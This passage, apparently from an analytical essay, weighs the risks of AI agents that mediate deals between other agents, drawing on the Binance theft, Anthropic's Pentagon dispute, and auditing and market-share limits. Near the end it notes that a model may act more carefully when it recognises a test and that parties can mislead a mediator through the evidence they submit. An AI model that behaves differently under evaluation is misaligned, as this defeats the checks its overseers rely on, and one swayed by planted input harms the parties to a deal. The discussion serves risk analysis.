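4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to bitcoin and others.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance hack, and North Korea denied it. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. This seems right. The theft at Bybit the year before had also relied on deceiving people with legitimate access. But Binance's tool was meant only for its own staff, whereas a mediator would have to accept messages from outsiders'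 agents constantly and would hold powers that many of those outsiders would like to use.

Binance promised to cover all customer losses and had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, so Binance had to cover the remaining $3.5 billion or so itself, which few mediators could afford to do.

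### Who controls the model

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is an early case of a government contesting who controls a model. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

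A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing the company for its views on AI regulation.

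On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

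Both sides' concerns would apply to a mediator. The Pentagon worried about depending on restrictions that the model's developer can set and change, and a mediator's users would depend on them too. But a developer that a government can exclude for refusing its terms will find it hard to promise other customers that it can resist official pressure. The exclusion also covers contractors' work for the department, so defence suppliers using a mediator built on Claude for that work would have had to replace it within 180 days.

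### Public logs

A mediator should publish enough about its decisions for agents to detect slight favouritism like that in the chicken game. If 100 agents in player 2's position pool their records, they have 1,200 rounds of evidence after playing 12 rounds each. Publishing decisions helps only if someone reads them, as with public certificate logs.

For random draws, a log can expose cheating much sooner. It relies on fingerprints made with a hash function, as certificate logs do:

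1. The mediator and both players each pick a long random number and publish its fingerprint, so that none of them can change it later.
2. Once all three fingerprints are public, the players reveal their numbers.
3. The mediator adds the three numbers and divides by 3. The remainder (0, 1 or 2) selects one of the three outcomes, and the mediator privately tells each player what to do.
4. After both have moved, the mediator reveals its own number, and anyone can check the fingerprints and the sum.

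The draw is fair as long as at least one of the three picked at random. A single false instruction exposes the mediator. The mediator could still leak the result to player 1, who would then go when both were supposed to wait, but the log would show that player 1 disobeyed.

Publishing every decision would reduce users' privacy, since competitors could learn what a company buys and what it pays. A mediator could instead publish only cryptographic fingerprints of its records and show the full records to the parties and an auditor. Most of its decisions would also be harder to check than a random draw, because arithmetic can't show whether it divided the cost of a late delivery fairly.

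### Separating holding from deciding

The mediator that decides who gets paid should not also hold the money. FTX did both and could quietly exempt its sister company from the rules. At Binance, the service that signed withdrawals kept signing them for the thieves for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

A separate custodian could carry out the mediator's instructions up to a limit and require human approval for anything larger. With a limit of $100 million an hour, four hours of theft would have cost Binance at most $400 million. But if customers had good reason to leave, the same limit would make $2 billion of honest withdrawals take 20 hours. Users would also have to pay two firms.

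### Money for losses

The clearing house in Paris had no default fund, and its failure shut the market for more than a year. A mediator needs money set aside before anything goes wrong. Insurance can provide some of it, but insurers rely on their customers not all claiming at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with the public positions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. The clearest new problem it found was dependence on a few foundation models, because one failure could produce claims from many insured companies together.

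Suppose ten mediators each serve 1,000 agents, and a failure at one mediator costs each of its agents €1,000, or €1 million in all. If the mediators fail independently, a shared fund of €2 million can cover failures at any two. If all ten run on the same model, they could fail on the same day, and the fund would need €10 million. At a capital cost of 6% a year, this raises the annual price of protection from €12 to €60 per agent.

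Some losses can't be repaired with money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agentic AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital, and that only prevention works against irreversible harm. If a mediator could make irreversible mistakes, such as releasing confidential designs to the wrong company, it would need strict limits on what it could do as well as a fund to cover losses.

### Auditors the mediator does not pay

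Wirecard chose and paid its own auditor. A mediator's users could instead pay into a common pool, and a supervisor would use it to pay randomly chosen auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

Suppose a mediator makes 100,000 decisions a month and an auditor re-examines 1,000 of them at random, at €20 each. If 0.5% of all decisions are corrupt, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%, which is good value for €20,000 a month. But if the mediator cheats only one company, in 100 decisions, the chance of missing all of them is about 37%. Agents that suspect bias should therefore be able to request an audit of their own cases, and to pay part of the cost so that they don't request one after every unfavourable decision.

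Auditors would also need access to more than one firm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the weaknesses. They also expect after-the-fact supervision to work poorly for AI that acts on its own. This is plausible for a mediator, which could settle thousands of deals before anyone read the first report, so some checks would have to run continuously.

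### Staged updates and a tested replacement

An AI mediator should receive updates in stages, as CrowdStrike's customers now do, although this delays urgent repairs. The mediator's faults may be less obvious than a crash. For example, an update that made it award sellers 2% more in every dispute would produce no error messages. Before releasing a new version, the operator should run it on last month's cases and compare its decisions with the old ones. Both sides of a deal would have to use the same version, and the operator would need a contract that kept the previous model available, since developers retire old ones.

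A replacement is useful only if users have tried it and have the records they need to switch. The Dutch government lacked such records in 2011, as did the banks that worked with Synapse. Users of an AI mediator should keep their own copies of its records and send some real work to a rival mediator, perhaps one day a month. The rival should run on a different model and in a different cloud.

A standby model would have helped in each of the Claude outages in August, but it is expensive for users, who seldom need it. The two models may also settle the same dispute differently, so agents could not be sure in advance how a deal would turn out.

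### Limits on share of use

Agent owners may each sensibly choose the most popular mediator and together make it too big to fail, as derivatives traders have done with the clearing house LCH. Reid and colleagues' framework helps explain why a company can't solve this alone. The company can keep a backup mediator, but only a common rule can limit how many others use the same service. Neither the EU's DORA nor the British regime for critical suppliers sets such a limit.

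A limit would have to count the underlying models and clouds, because ten mediators built on one model are close to a single mediator. It would also have to require spare capacity. If four models each serve a quarter of the agents and one fails, each of the others must take on a third more work, and those without room for it could fail too, as Microsoft's gateways did. The same rule should limit how much of a mediator's business comes from one customer, since a single broker with more than half the market brought down the Caisse in Paris.

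A limit on a mediator's size is probably the most expensive of the requirements. Agents with several mediators, like traders with several clearing houses, could not offset gains at one against losses at another. A good mediator would also have to turn away customers, who might then end up with a worse one. A limit therefore makes little sense while mediators are small and experimental, but it is much easier to introduce before one dominates the market than afterwards.

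### Where the comparison with older intermediaries fails

An operator can test an AI mediator by showing copies of it a simulated market crash. The operator can also give a thousand copies the same dispute with the parties' names swapped, and count how often the decision changes. Human arbitrators cannot be tested this thoroughly. A supervisor who inspected the Caisse in October 1974 had no comparable way to test how its managers would act in a crash.

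This method's weakness is that a model may behave differently when tested. Invented company names or unrealistic sums can reveal a test, and a model that recognises it may be more careful than in ordinary use. Replaying real cases from the log makes tests more realistic, but no test has real money at stake. If all thousand copies recognise the test, they provide little more evidence than one would.

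People can also manipulate a model through its inputs. Peregrine's owner had to rent a post office box and forge signatures to deceive his supervisors. An agent that sends evidence to an AI mediator writes directly to the system that decides, and a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. In Ng and Shen's market, the saboteurs could only manipulate the other agents, because the mediator considered only the terms of each trade. A real mediator could do the same, but then it could not settle a dispute over whether the cloth was wool.

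A model also has no capital of its own to lose, so it has no shareholders who would gain from a gamble like the one in Paris. But this also means that fines and lawsuits can influence a mediator only through the companies behind it. When something goes wrong, the operator may still be tempted to wait and hope, and it can blame the developer, who can blame how the operator set up the system. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to what each company knew and could have prevented, while keeping the user primarily responsible. That seems fair, though courts could take years to work out each party's share.

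### The case for a central mediator anyway

A mediator that fails in some of these ways may still be better than none. One stable way to play the chicken game without a mediator is for each player to go at random one time in three. Each then averages a payoff of 4.67, and they crash in one round out of nine. If a mediator favours player 1 in a tenth of rounds, player 2 still averages slightly more, at 4.7. Player 2 does worse than without a mediator only if the mediator favours player 1 in more than one round in nine.

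Ng and Shen's figures also support using a mediator. Suppose a mediator either works as well as theirs did or fails so badly that agents earn nothing. On average, it would still beat talk alone unless it failed in more than (1,556 − 1,209)/1,556, or 22%, of cases. An intermediary that failed that often would soon lose its customers. A supervisor can also inspect one mediator more easily than thousands of private deals between agents, and regulators had good reason to prefer clearing houses after Lehman's collapse.

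These averages leave out the danger that all the agents lose at once, when none can help the others. They also account only for the future gains agents lose when a mediator fails, but a mediator that holds their money could lose that too. The case for central mediation is therefore strong when sums are small and mistakes are reversible, and much weaker when a single failure could ruin most users.

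The arrangement is also stronger when agents can choose whether to use the mediator. Agents in the simulation settled 42% of their trades directly, and Ng and Shen recorded no cheating in those trades. They suggest that the option of going to the mediator kept partners honest. The mediator should be disciplined in the same way if agents can trade without it, but only if their owners maintain direct contacts and records during the years when the mediator works well.
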